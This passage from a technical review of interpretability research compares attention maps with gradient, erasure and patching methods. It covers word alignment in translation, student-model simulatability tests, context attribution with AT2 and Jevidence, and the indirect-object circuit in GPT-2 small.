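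The advantage of single-layer norms over relevance propagation also depends on the reference links. Pitorro and Treviso could apply relevance propagation only to the two models of the first Mamba version. On those models, single-layer norms led by 3 or 4 points on the human links and by 18 or 19 on the automatic ones. The comparison may also favour single layers because the best of many layers is picked for its match to the reference, whereas a whole-model method produces only one result. Choosing the layer by agreement between two translation directions, as Chen and colleagues proposed, would make the comparison fairer.

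A whole-model score should also include the influence of context, grammar and the prefix. AER does not reward including these influences, so a higher AER does not prove that the score is less faithful.

### Eight heads for live translation

The live translation system in *AlignAtt4LLM* uses self-attention in Gemma-4 E4B, a decoder-only model with no encoder-decoder attention map. The model drafts up to 16 new tokens at a time. The system reads the draft left to right and stops when the most-attended source word lies beyond what the speaker has said so far. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's objection matters little here because the system needs only a plausible alignment.

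Using only selected heads makes alignment much more accurate. For English to German, the eight calibrated heads pointed to the correct source word 90.4% of the time, compared with 68.5% for all 336 heads together. The gains for Chinese and Italian were 28 and 24 points. The selected heads are concentrated in the later layers.

The effect on the finished translations was much smaller. In a separate English-to-German comparison, using all the heads instead of eight raised an automatic quality score from 0.879 to 0.885 and the average delay from 1.96 to 2.06 seconds. The stopping rule depends only on whether a source word has already been spoken, so it can probably still work when many links are wrong by a word or two.

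## Explanations judged by what a student model learns from them

Student-model tests measure how much an explanation helps a student network reproduce its teacher's behaviour. As with word alignments, an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

### Explanations shown only in training

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) measured simulation accuracy, the share of new inputs on which the student gives the same answer as the teacher, whether or not that answer is correct. Their students saw explanations during training but not during the test. Otherwise, a method could score well by encoding the teacher's answer in the explanation, for example by highlighting the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one.

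Pruthi and colleagues used a BERT classifier of film reviews as the teacher and marked the 10% of tokens that each method scored highest. Some students learned through attention regularisation, which pulls their attention towards the marked tokens. Others learned to predict the marks as well as the verdict (multitask learning), which also works for a network without attention. As a control, they used a label code that marked the first tenth of each positive review and the second tenth of each negative one. The table gives simulation accuracy for two of the students.

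| Explanation | BERT-base, attention regularisation, 2,000 reviews | Recurrent network without attention, 4,000 reviews | Recurrent network without attention, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 71.1% | 85.1% |
| Random tokens | 92.4% | 75.8% | 86.4% |
| Label code | 88.3% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| LIME | 92.6% | 77.1% | 87.1% |
| Gradient times input | 92.2% | 77.0% | 85.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6% | 78.8% | 87.3% |
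| Attention | 95.2% | 78.1% | 88.3% |

Attention maps also did well with the recurrent student, which has no attention to regularise, so their success may not depend on attention regularisation. They raised that student's score by 7 points with 4,000 reviews, but random marks raised it by 4.7 and the label code by 6.3, so most of the gain may come from the extra training task rather than from the choice of words. With 8,000 reviews, attention maps beat random marks by 1.9 points.

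The results agreed only moderately with erasure tests. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores but was among the less helpful methods for student models. Pruthi and colleagues also asked 30 crowdworkers to predict the teacher model's outputs after studying marked reviews. The crowdworkers were right 69% of the time after seeing attention marks, 68% after LIME marks and 75% after random marks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

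Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, went further and adjusted the explanations to teach better. They gave each of the teacher's attention heads a weight and tuned the weights to improve the student's simulation accuracy, leaving the teacher unchanged. Students trained on 1,000 film reviews matched the teacher's predictions 83.4% of the time without explanations, 81.8% with integrated gradients, 85.7% with average attention across all heads and 92.6% with the tuned weights. In predicting translation quality, however, students learned better from the length of the gradient than from average attention at two of three training sizes.

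The tuned maps also agreed better with evidence that people had marked in film reviews, so this standard may partly measure plausibility. The tuning does not test whether the teacher relied on the selected heads. Fernandes and colleagues themselves advise caution about judging explanations only by how well they help a student simulate the teacher.

### A proxy that reads only the chosen words

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, gave their student much less information. At each step, they used an explanation method to pick one source word and one word of the translation so far. The student, a separate proxy network, then had to predict the teacher's next word from these two words alone. They measured the student's perplexity, where lower values mean better predictions. The perplexity is 10 if the student always gives the teacher's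 word a probability of one tenth.

Training a proxy avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues ran the teacher on only the words picked by erasure, with the rest masked, perplexity was 54.3, compared with 5.5 for the best proxy. The table gives proxy results for Transformers translating into English.

| Method | German, small dataset | German, large dataset | Chinese, large dataset | French, large dataset |
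|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 5.5 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| Size of the gradient | 10.8 | 15.1 | 16.5 | 11.8 |
| Attention | 13.9 | 17.0 | 27.3 | 41.1 |
| Gradient times input | 119.5 | 197.4 | 263.5 | 163.7 |

Attention ranked third every time. The order was different when the methods were scored against human alignments on the large Chinese dataset, where attention had a lower alignment error rate than gradient size (42.1 against 49.3). The proxy test also covers translated words that annotators leave unlinked, which made up 5% to 9% of the words in the three alignment test sets.

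However, the proxy receives the chosen words at test time, and erasure and gradients choose them using the word that the teacher has already predicted, so the choice itself can reveal that prediction. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, in an extreme case, a system trained to select features for classification can encode the class in its choice of a single feature, so a second model does not need the feature's value. Erasure is not trained to select words, so its leak may be small. But attention weights cannot depend on the word about to be predicted, which puts attention at a disadvantage if the leak matters.

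### Attribution maps inside a translation student

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues inserted whole attribution maps into a student model's attention. The teachers were two pretrained translation systems, Marian-MT (about 74 million parameters) and the multilingual mBART (610 million). The student had Marian-MT's architecture but started untrained. It learned to translate German, French and Arabic into English from 220,000 sentence pairs per language.

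They computed eight kinds of map, each with a score for every pair of source and target tokens. For attention, they averaged the weights over all layers and heads. For the gradient methods, they reduced each token's vector to its length, which discards the sign. They then rescaled the scores for each target token to run from 0 to 1. If A is a head's matrix of attention scores before the softmax and E is the map, the student used one of four matrices in place of A:

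- addition: A + E
- multiplication: A times E, entry by entry
- averaging: (A + E)/2
- replacement: E alone

When the student learned to produce human translations, multiplication in the encoder's self-attention gave the highest BLEU for every method, teacher and language. The table shows the gains over a student without maps, which scored about 26 BLEU for German, 27 for French and 41 for Arabic.

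| Method | Marian-MT: German, French, Arabic | mBART: German, French, Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | +20.0, +28.8, +25.6 | +12.9, +32.6, +32.7 |
| Value zeroing | +19.9, +27.1, +27.9 | +25.3, +35.9, +33.7 |
| Layer gradient times activation | +11.8, +15.1, +16.7 | +6.2, +15.8, +18.9 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.6, +13.1, +13.4 | +2.7, +10.4, +12.8 |
| DeepLIFT | +8.3, +10.7, +13.4 | +2.4, +11.0, +13.6 |
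| Length of the gradient | +8.0, +10.9, +13.4 | +2.3, +10.9, +13.8 |
| Gradient times input | +7.9, +10.6, +13.2 | +2.1, +10.4, +13.0 |
| GradientSHAP | +3.3, +6.5, +7.3 | −1.2, +5.6, +7.6 |

DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference input through the network, and GradientSHAP averages gradients over random baselines and noisy inputs. Layer gradient times activation is gradient times input computed at the encoder's last layer, which passes its vectors to the decoder. Using that layer raised the German gain with Marian-MT from 7.9 to 11.8, so part of the gradient methods' deficit comes from the layer at which researchers compute them. Gradient methods did poorly here even though smoothed gradients had aligned words better than last-layer attention in Ding and colleagues' tests.

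The gains were less consistent with mBART's maps for German. Integrated gradients changed BLEU by 0.0 with addition, −2.6 with averaging and +0.1 with replacement. Attention lowered BLEU by 1 to 2 points with these three operations. Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute this to mBART putting most of its attention weight on the last source token. Value zeroing raised BLEU by at least 14 points with every operation, perhaps because it gives a low score to a token that draws much attention but carries little content.

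Putting the maps in the encoder-decoder attention, which links source and target positions, mostly made translation worse. For German, Marian-MT's attention maps lowered BLEU by 8.9 points with addition and 10.1 with replacement. The largest gain in any language was 4.7 points, from integrated gradients for French. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the student's translation diverges from the one used to compute the map, so the scores at each step no longer fit the word it is writing.

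They also had the student reproduce Marian-MT's own translations, a test closer to simulation. For German, the student scored 54.6 without maps and 75.4 with attention maps. Across the three languages, attention maps raised the score by 21 to 30 points, value zeroing by 20 to 30 and integrated gradients by 13 to 23.

### Which maps a transformer can reproduce

To explain these differences, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another network, the Attributor, to predict each kind of map. This small transformer, with three encoder and three decoder layers, reads a sentence and its translation, and the scores of its final attention layer form the predicted map. They then compared how accurately it predicted each method's map with how much that map had helped the student.

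For each target token, they counted how many of the three highest-scored source tokens were also in the Attributor's top three. Across the eight methods, this overlap correlated with the student's BLEU at 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the language and operation. Accuracy over the whole map was a poor guide to BLEU, which had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.56 with the Attributor's overall error. Maps with larger errors tended to help slightly more, largely because value zeroing combined a large error with a large gain.

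Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that "the student benefits from what it can imitate". This fits the results, but it concerns how easily a transformer can imitate a map, not how well the map reflects the teacher's reasoning. The Attributor produces its map with an attention layer, so attention maps should be easy for it to imitate. Each correlation is also based on only eight methods, with attention and value zeroing far ahead of the rest.

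A map can also be easy to predict without being useful. One that always highlighted the last source token would be trivial to reproduce but would give the student no information. The Attributor predicted mBART's attention more accurately than any other map, largely because of that token, yet value zeroing helped the student more.

### Usefulness and faithfulness

The main difficulty with these gains is that the student receives the map at test time, and the map depends on the translation the student has to produce. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this and call it an "oracle setting". They use BLEU to compare explanation methods, not to measure how well the student would translate ordinary text. They also describe the map as a kind of memory from which the student can reconstruct the translation.

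One of their examples shows how this could work. The German sentence *Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre* has the reference translation "I thought that would be the end of it". Without a map, the student wrote "I thought it was finished", a reasonable translation. With mBART's attention map, it wrote "I thought it would be the end of it". The German does not require the phrase "the end of it", so the student probably got a hint of the English wording from the map.

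The success of the encoder maps also suggests that they leak the translation to the student. Encoder self-attention relates German positions to other German positions, whereas the map relates German positions to English ones. Combining the two entry by entry puts the scores for the fifth English token at the fifth German position, whatever word is there. The map can hardly show the student which German words belong together, but the student can learn to decode the translation from it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues likewise suggest that the encoder makes information about future target words available to the whole sequence.

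The ranking could still be informative if every method leaked equally, but there is no reason to expect that they do. Even attention can reveal a target word because of the one-step shift, in which heads in the lower layers often align the word that the decoder has just produced.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested random maps and nearly diagonal ones, which lowered BLEU by 2 to 4 points. The gains therefore depend on what the maps contain. But neither control contains information about the wording of a particular translation, so the controls cannot show whether the student gains from information about the teacher or about the answer. Using the teacher's translation as the target does not solve this problem, because the map then depends on the teacher's answer.

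One possible correction is to measure how much of the answer the explanation gives away. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) checks whether a model can predict the answer from the explanation alone, splits the examples into leaking and non-leaking groups, and averages the gains of the two groups. If explanations raise accuracy by 30 points in the leaking group and by 2 in the other, the adjusted gain is 16 points, 15 of which come from the leaking group. For this reason, Pruthi and colleagues object that averaging does not remove the problem. Leaks are also difficult to detect. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), a metric designed to detect leaks missed explanations deliberately built to encode the label.

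Withholding the maps at test time would remove the direct leak and could change the ranking. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two designs on question-answering models. In one, a language model read an explanation of one answer and predicted the question-answering model's answer to another question about the same passage. In the other, a student saw explanations only in training. The study did not test attention, but for attribution explanations turned into sentences, the gains in the two designs had weak or negative rank correlations.

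Another control would keep the translation fixed and change only the network that explains it. Under forced decoding, Marian-MT and mBART can both produce maps for the same Marian-MT translation. One student would train with Marian-MT's maps and another with mBART's, and neither would see maps at test time. If the first student was better at reproducing Marian-MT's new translations, including its mistakes, and the second was better when both had to imitate mBART, the maps would contain information specific to each teacher. Word alignments from fast-align could serve as a third condition, since they contain no information about either network.

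Hong and Roth made a similar swap with written reasoning instead of attribution maps. When the language model was given Llama-3's reasoning, the share of Llama-3's answers it predicted exactly rose by 24.0 percentage points. With the same reasoning, the share for two other models' answers rose by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of the gain did not depend on whose reasoning it was.

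## Tracing a language model's answer to its context

A language model often answers from documents in its prompt, and a reader who wants to check the answer needs to know which passage it came from. Context attribution scores each passage by its influence on the answer. Researchers usually consider a passage influential if the model would be less likely to give the same answer without it.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use a report on an American football game as an example. Asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal, the small language model Phi-3.5-mini answers 21 yards and adds that the kicker made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. A good attribution method should pick out those three distances from the many other numbers in the report.

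### Removing one passage at a time

For a question Q, a context C and the model's response R, the leave-one-out effect of passage i is

τᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without passage i)

If removing a passage lowers the probability of the response from 0.8 to 0.2, the passage's score is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Scoring each sentence of a 50-sentence context takes 51 forward passes per answer: one with the full context and one with each sentence removed.

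*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts, the first of which is to store keys and values. In a decoder-only model, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and earlier ones, so removing the tenth passage leaves those of the first nine unchanged. Reusing them saves about half the computation in theory and made the calculation 1.6 times as fast in practice.

The second shortcut is to remove whole paragraphs first, then test sentences only in the paragraphs with the largest effects. With ten paragraphs of five sentences each, testing every sentence takes 50 passes over nearly the full text. Keeping two paragraphs reduces this to ten passes over nearly the full text and ten over a much shorter one. This works if a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two on HotpotQA,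 a set of questions that each require facts from two passages.

The third shortcut is to score the large model's answer with a smaller model from the same family. Effects in Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 and 0.88 with those in the 70-billion-parameter model. Together, the shortcuts can make attribution more than 300 times faster, so that it runs about 30 times faster than generating the answer. Liu and colleagues compared the results with exact leave-one-out effects, and no other method they tested, including summed attention and gradient length, both used less compute and was more accurate.

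### One coefficient for each head

AttriBoT still has to run some model on altered text for every new answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this with AT2 (Attribution with Attention), which predicts the effects of removal from the attention weights. For each head h, AT2 adds up the attention on a passage's tokens and averages the total over the tokens of the answer. It then combines the results, Aₕ(s), across heads:

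score of passage s = Σₕ θₕAₕ(s)

Each head h has its own coefficient θₕ, which is the same for every text. Averaged attention is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and ran the model 32 times on each, blocking attention to each context token with a probability of one half. AT2 predicts the outcome of a run by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain. An optimiser adjusts the coefficients so that these sums correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the original answer in each run. This takes 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. After that, scoring a new answer requires only its attention weights.

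The table shows an invented model with four heads and three passages, of which only passage B changes the answer when removed. The rest of each head's attention falls outside the passages.

| Head | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.1 |
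| Average | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| Weighted sum | 0.055 | 0.595 | 0.045 | – |

The average ranks A first and the weighted sum ranks B first, although both use the same twelve attention weights. The remaining scores add up to 0.10 if a training run removes B and 0.64 if it removes A. The answer becomes unlikely only in the run that removes B, so these coefficients predict the outcomes well.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 by removing the five highest-scored sources and measuring how far the log-probability of the answer fell. They also removed random sets of sources and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradient length on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, over four datasets of news summaries and questions. It also beat them at tracing a reasoning model's final answer to its written reasoning.

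The strongest alternative fitted a separate linear model to each answer, using 32 to 256 random removals. AT2 performed about as well as this method with a substantial number of removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. AT2's scoring step took less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass. The alternative needs at least 32 forward passes per answer for similar accuracy, so after about 2,000 answers AT2 has saved as much computation as its training used.

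### What averaging loses

In the football example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that one head in layer 19 put high weights on the three field-goal distances, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated parts of the report. Phi-3.5-mini has 1,024 heads, so a weight of 0.6 from one head adds less than 0.0006 to the average over all of them. Small weights from many heads on an irrelevant word can add up to more than that, and in this example the token with the highest average score seemed arbitrary.

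The softmax makes this worse because every head's attention weights sum to the same total, whether or not the head's output affects the answer. Averaging therefore counts all heads equally. The coefficients correct for this, and a negative coefficient can make a head's attention count against a passage.

Attention times gradient makes a similar correction and recalculates it for every text. AT2 instead uses one fixed coefficient per head, learned from large changes to the input. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions did about as well as those learned from the task being tested. This suggests that the useful heads keep much the same role from text to text, since a single coefficient would work badly if a head's role varied greatly.

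The attention weights contain much of the information needed to predict how removing a passage affects the model's answer. But an attention map does not show which heads contain that information, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues had to intervene on the model to identify those heads.

They also used the scores to improve answers on HotpotQA, where most of the passages in each prompt are irrelevant. After the model had answered once, they kept only the highest-scored passages and had it answer again. Over 4,000 questions, the new answers matched the reference answers better than the originals did. AT2 improved the answers more than averaged attention or a separate linear model with 32 removals did. This shows that AT2 tends to keep useful passages, but it is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because a faithful method would also keep an irrelevant passage if it had caused a wrong first answer.

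### Attention, gradients and interventions

Attribution scores can be tested against activation patching as well as text removal. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) used patching to test several scores in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. For each text, they patched the contributions of highly ranked tokens and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell.

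The paper's method, HETA, multiplies two quantities. The first is a version of rollout that follows only paths ending at the predicted token and accounts for the size of the value vectors. The second averages a measure of curvature (how quickly the gradient changes near the input) with the change in the model's predictions when a mask replaces the token. The table gives results for 2,000 texts. The last two columns show how many of a method's top ten tokens had almost no effect when patched.

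| Method | Correlation with patching, GPT-J 6B | Correlation with patching, Llama-3.1-70B | Little effect, GPT-J 6B | Little effect, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.41 | 0.40 | 35% | 36% |
| Rollout | 0.49 | 0.47 | 30% | 31% |
| HETA without its rollout part | 0.53 | 0.51 | 27% | 28% |
| Ranking from interventions alone | 0.62 | 0.59 | 21% | 23% |
| HETA | 0.78 | 0.75 | 12% | 14% |

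Rollout did slightly better than gradients here, though neither was accurate. Removing rollout from HETA lowered the correlation by about a quarter of a point on both models, so attention contributed information that curvature and masking did not.

HETA has an advantage over rollout and gradients in this comparison because its masking term is itself an intervention, but a second test shows that masking explains only part of its lead. Pramanik and colleagues moved value vectors from a text with the relevant evidence into one without it and checked whether each method's top five tokens included the evidence. They did in 86% of cases for HETA, 73% for HETA without the masking term, 52% for integrated gradients and 41% for rollout. Whether attention or gradients did better therefore depended on the intervention and the type of gradient.

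Other results in the paper are weaker evidence. HETA's largest leads were on the soft erasure tests that Huang and Chan criticised for depending on the average size of the scores. HETA also scored up to 5.10 on another measure whose stated definition allows at most 1.

### From answers to decisions

In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) adapted AT2 to "System One" models, which are language models that choose from a fixed list of answers in a single forward pass, without writing any text. They also used a different standard, looking for the passages that a person would cite as evidence for the correct answer, whether or not the model relied on them.

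The Jevidence method learns coefficients for attention heads as AT2 does, but with three changes. It uses only the layers in which a token can attend to the whole preceding text. It is trained to predict leave-one-out effects instead of the effects of random removals. It reads attention from several positions just before the end of the prompt as well as from the last position, where the model makes its decision. Each head has one coefficient for its attention from the last position and another for its average attention from the earlier ones.

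The table shows how often the top-ranked passage was one that people had marked, across 3,279 questions from seven datasets. The "tuned" models had extra training for making decisions. ContextCite fits a separate linear model to each answer, here with 128 removals.

| Method | Gemma 31B, tuned | Gemma 31B | Qwen 27B, tuned | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
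| Word overlap with the question | 39.2% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| Summed attention, last position | 15.6% | 16.6% | 23.5% | 16.2% |
| Summed attention, last four positions | 76.4% | 80.9% | 12.6% | 13.5% |
| AT2 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Leave-one-out | 78.4% | 62.9% | 80.4% | 73.2% |
| ContextCite | 86.4% | 79.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |
| Jevidence | 90.3% | 88.9% | 85.1% | 77.9% |

Jevidence beat AT2 on all four models, but the comparison used AT2 in a way it was not designed for. AT2 normally averages attention over the tokens of a written answer. These models don't write an answer, so Cheng and colleagues used only the attention from the last position of the prompt. Across eight models, using earlier positions instead raised the share of correct top passages from 63.1% to 83.5%, the largest gain from any single change. By the last position, the network may already have collected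 the evidence at earlier ones, leaving little direct attention to the document.

Adding up the attention from the last four positions, without any learned coefficients, worked well in the Gemma models but was barely better than chance in the Qwen models. Averaging can therefore fail because it includes the wrong heads, the wrong positions or both, and the combination that works varies between model families.

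The Qwen models are also harder to trace because some of their layers use linear attention. These layers carry information forward without a softmax attention matrix, so they lack the usual attention weights that AT2 and Jevidence need. Both methods therefore use only the ordinary attention layers. Blocking attention to a token also does not hide it from the linear layers, so Cheng and colleagues deleted tokens from the input when they trained AT2. Jevidence still ranked a marked passage first for 77.9% of questions on the untuned Qwen 27B model, so the ordinary attention layers contained much of the relevant information.

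Some of Gemma's layers can attend only to the preceding 1,024 tokens. When these layers were left out, the share of AT2's top passages that were correct rose by roughly 14 to 22 percentage points.

Jevidence added 2% to 7% to the model's decision time, while leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long as the decision with Jevidence. However, the learned scores can be fragile. For the tuned Qwen 27B model on questions about financial reports, reading seven earlier positions gave 93.5%, but reading eight gave 69.3%.

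Jevidence often ranked the marked evidence first even when the model's decision was wrong. On a small tuned Qwen model, it did so for 90.2% of correct decisions and 77.6% of wrong ones. This ranking can help someone find the right answer, but it is harder to interpret as an explanation of a mistake. The model may have attended to the right passage and misused it, or the score may have missed what caused the error.

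### Answers the model already knew

A passage that supports an answer can look irrelevant in a leave-one-out test if the model already learned the answer in training. For example, if removing a passage that correctly states the capital of France lowers the answer's probability only from 0.95 to 0.94, the passage's leave-one-out effect is about 0.01, much the same as an irrelevant passage's.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared how each method ranked passages before and after fine-tuning (further training) the model on documents that contained some of the same knowledge. They argue that a passage that contributes to an answer should keep its rank even if the model has since learned its content.

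The tests covered four methods, including AttriBoT and ContextCite, but not AT2. On Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top positions count most. The methods also had trouble identifying useful passages before fine-tuning. Keeping only AttriBoT's top passage preserved 25% of the accuracy that the full context had added, and removing that passage lost 38%.

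Trinh and colleagues then built a set of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents not used in fine-tuning. They used the attribution scores to guess whether the information came from the prompt or from training, but the scores could not reliably separate the two.

Whether a changed ranking is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. Someone looking for a citation needs the supporting passage, even if the model could have answered without it. But if fine-tuning makes the model rely less on the prompt, scores that accurately measure the prompt's influence should change too. The low agreement is therefore clear evidence against using these scores to find all the support for an answer, but weaker evidence that they measure the text's influence incorrectly.

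### Explanation or fast erasure?

AT2 learns from the effects of removing text, and both of its main tests also measure those effects. Its accuracy therefore supports describing it as a fast predictor of erasure rather than an independent explanation. AT2 inherits erasure's weaknesses, such as unnatural inputs, and its success does not separately confirm that erasure identifies the right passages.

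Despite this objection, the result still shows that attention weights contain information about the effects of removing passages. AT2's coefficients are fixed before a new text arrives, so its ranking of the new passages can come only from their attention weights. If the weights lacked this information, no choice of coefficients would help.

Some of that information may be simple. For example, a head that attends to repeated words could help predict which passage matters without showing how the model used it. In the decision models, word overlap with the question found marked evidence 39.2% of the time, nearly as often as AT2 did on the untuned Gemma model (41.5%). A stricter test would fit a linear model to word overlap, passage length and position, using the same removals, and measure how much AT2 adds.

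Jevidence shows that such a score can also differ usefully from the effects it learned from. Cheng and colleagues looked at questions where removing any one marked passage lowered the probability of the model's answer by less than 0.05, but removing all of them lowered it by at least that much. Leave-one-out could not detect the model's dependence on these passages because the passages could substitute for one another. Jevidence ranked a marked passage first more often than leave-one-out did, by at least 20 percentage points on the tuned Gemma 31B model and 34 on the untuned one.

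Jevidence had a similarly large lead on questions that the model could answer without the document. For those questions, a low leave-one-out score is correct because the model did not need the passage, so agreement with human evidence is not a sign of faithfulness. Jevidence's overall advantage therefore comes partly from better detection of shared influence and partly from a preference for passages that merely look relevant.

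A large coefficient also does not show that a head causes the answer, since the head may attend to the same passages as other heads that do. Testing for causation requires patching or switching off the head itself, which neither AT2 nor Jevidence does when learning the coefficients.

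## Attention patterns and patching effects in circuits

Researchers looking for a circuit, a small set of network components and connections that carries out a behaviour, patch attention heads and switch them off. They usually also record where each head attends, which allows a direct comparison between a head's attention and its effect.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured success by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

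To find the heads that act directly on the answer, they used path patching. For a single head, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, but take the chosen head's output from the altered version and hold all the other heads at their original outputs.
3. Record how much the logit difference changes.

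No other head's output can change in the second step, so the result is the patched head's direct effect on the logits. The altered sentence lacks the repeated name that makes "Mary" the right answer.

Only a few of the model's 144 heads had a large direct effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference sharply, so they normally support "Mary". Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so they normally work against "Mary".

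Wang and colleagues call the three supporting heads name movers. At the last position of the sentence, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". Wang and colleagues also compared each head's attention to a name with how far its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit. Over 500 sentences, the correlation between the two was above 0.81.

A second test left out the attention weights and passed the vector at a name's position after the first feed-forward network through the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that position. For each name mover, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A name mover's matrices copy whatever name the head attends to, so its attention map is a good guide to what it writes.

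### Heads that lower the name they attend to

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logits of those names. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the value and output matrices, these heads passed the copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. A bright cell at "Mary" therefore means that the logit of "Mary" is raised if the head is 9.9 and lowered if it is 10.7. Norm-weighted attention cannot separate the two cases either, because it uses only the length of a vector, which has no sign.

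Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads and measured its logit difference with all other heads switched off. Each of the circuit's two negative heads lowered this difference substantially. It was 4.07 with both negative heads removed, 3.13 with only head 10.7 restored, and 3.27 with only head 11.10 restored.

Such heads are useful in ordinary text, though they seem like a defect in this task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "All's fair in love and". The earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers the logit for that word, which makes "war" more likely.

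McDougall and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token's logit was among the ten it lowered most. For 95.7%, a query that represented a predicted token matched that token's own key better than any other. They then kept only the head's suppression of attended tokens that the model was already predicting, and replaced the rest of its output with averages. The reduced head accounted for 76.9% of the original head's direct effect on predictions across a large sample of web text.

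Head 10.7's attention to "Mary" is therefore evidence that the earlier layers already favour "Mary". It is weaker evidence of which word that prediction came from.

A negative head can also help with the names task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium and found one active negative head, 19.1. It attends only to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. It contributes more to the correct answer than any other head, as measured by path patching, although its attention map highlights the wrong name.

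### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues next removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with their averages over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the removal and called them backup name movers.

Four of these eight heads had attention patterns much like those of the name movers even before the removal. Two more attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both. A search of the attention maps for heads that focus on "Mary" would therefore have found several that contributed little while the name movers were working. Relying on ablation, however, would have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that the name movers hardly matter.

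McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of this compensation to the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and the negative heads respond by subtracting 1. Removing the name movers leaves the negative heads with nothing to suppress, so the logit difference falls by 2 instead of 3. Much of the remaining compensation came from backup heads, which started to support the correct name after the name movers were removed.

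Path patching and ablation would both be correct in this example. Path patching gives 3 because it holds the other heads fixed, and ablation gives 2 because it lets them change. The result of comparing a head's attention with its effect therefore depends on which effect the researcher measured.

The circuit is also an imperfect reference. On its own, it reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. Some heads outside the circuit must therefore be able to perform part of its function.

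### What earlier heads have already moved

The name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John" because of four heads in layers 7 and 8, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). From the last position, these heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Their outputs change the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John".

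The attention map suggests that the S-inhibition heads pass on the name "John". To test this, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations changed the repeated name, and others changed the position of its first occurrence. The table gives the resulting logit difference.

| Information about the repeated name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
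| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Changing the name weakened the preference for "Mary" but did not reverse it, whereas changing the position made the model prefer "John". These heads therefore mostly pass on the location of the first "John", although they don't attend to it directly.

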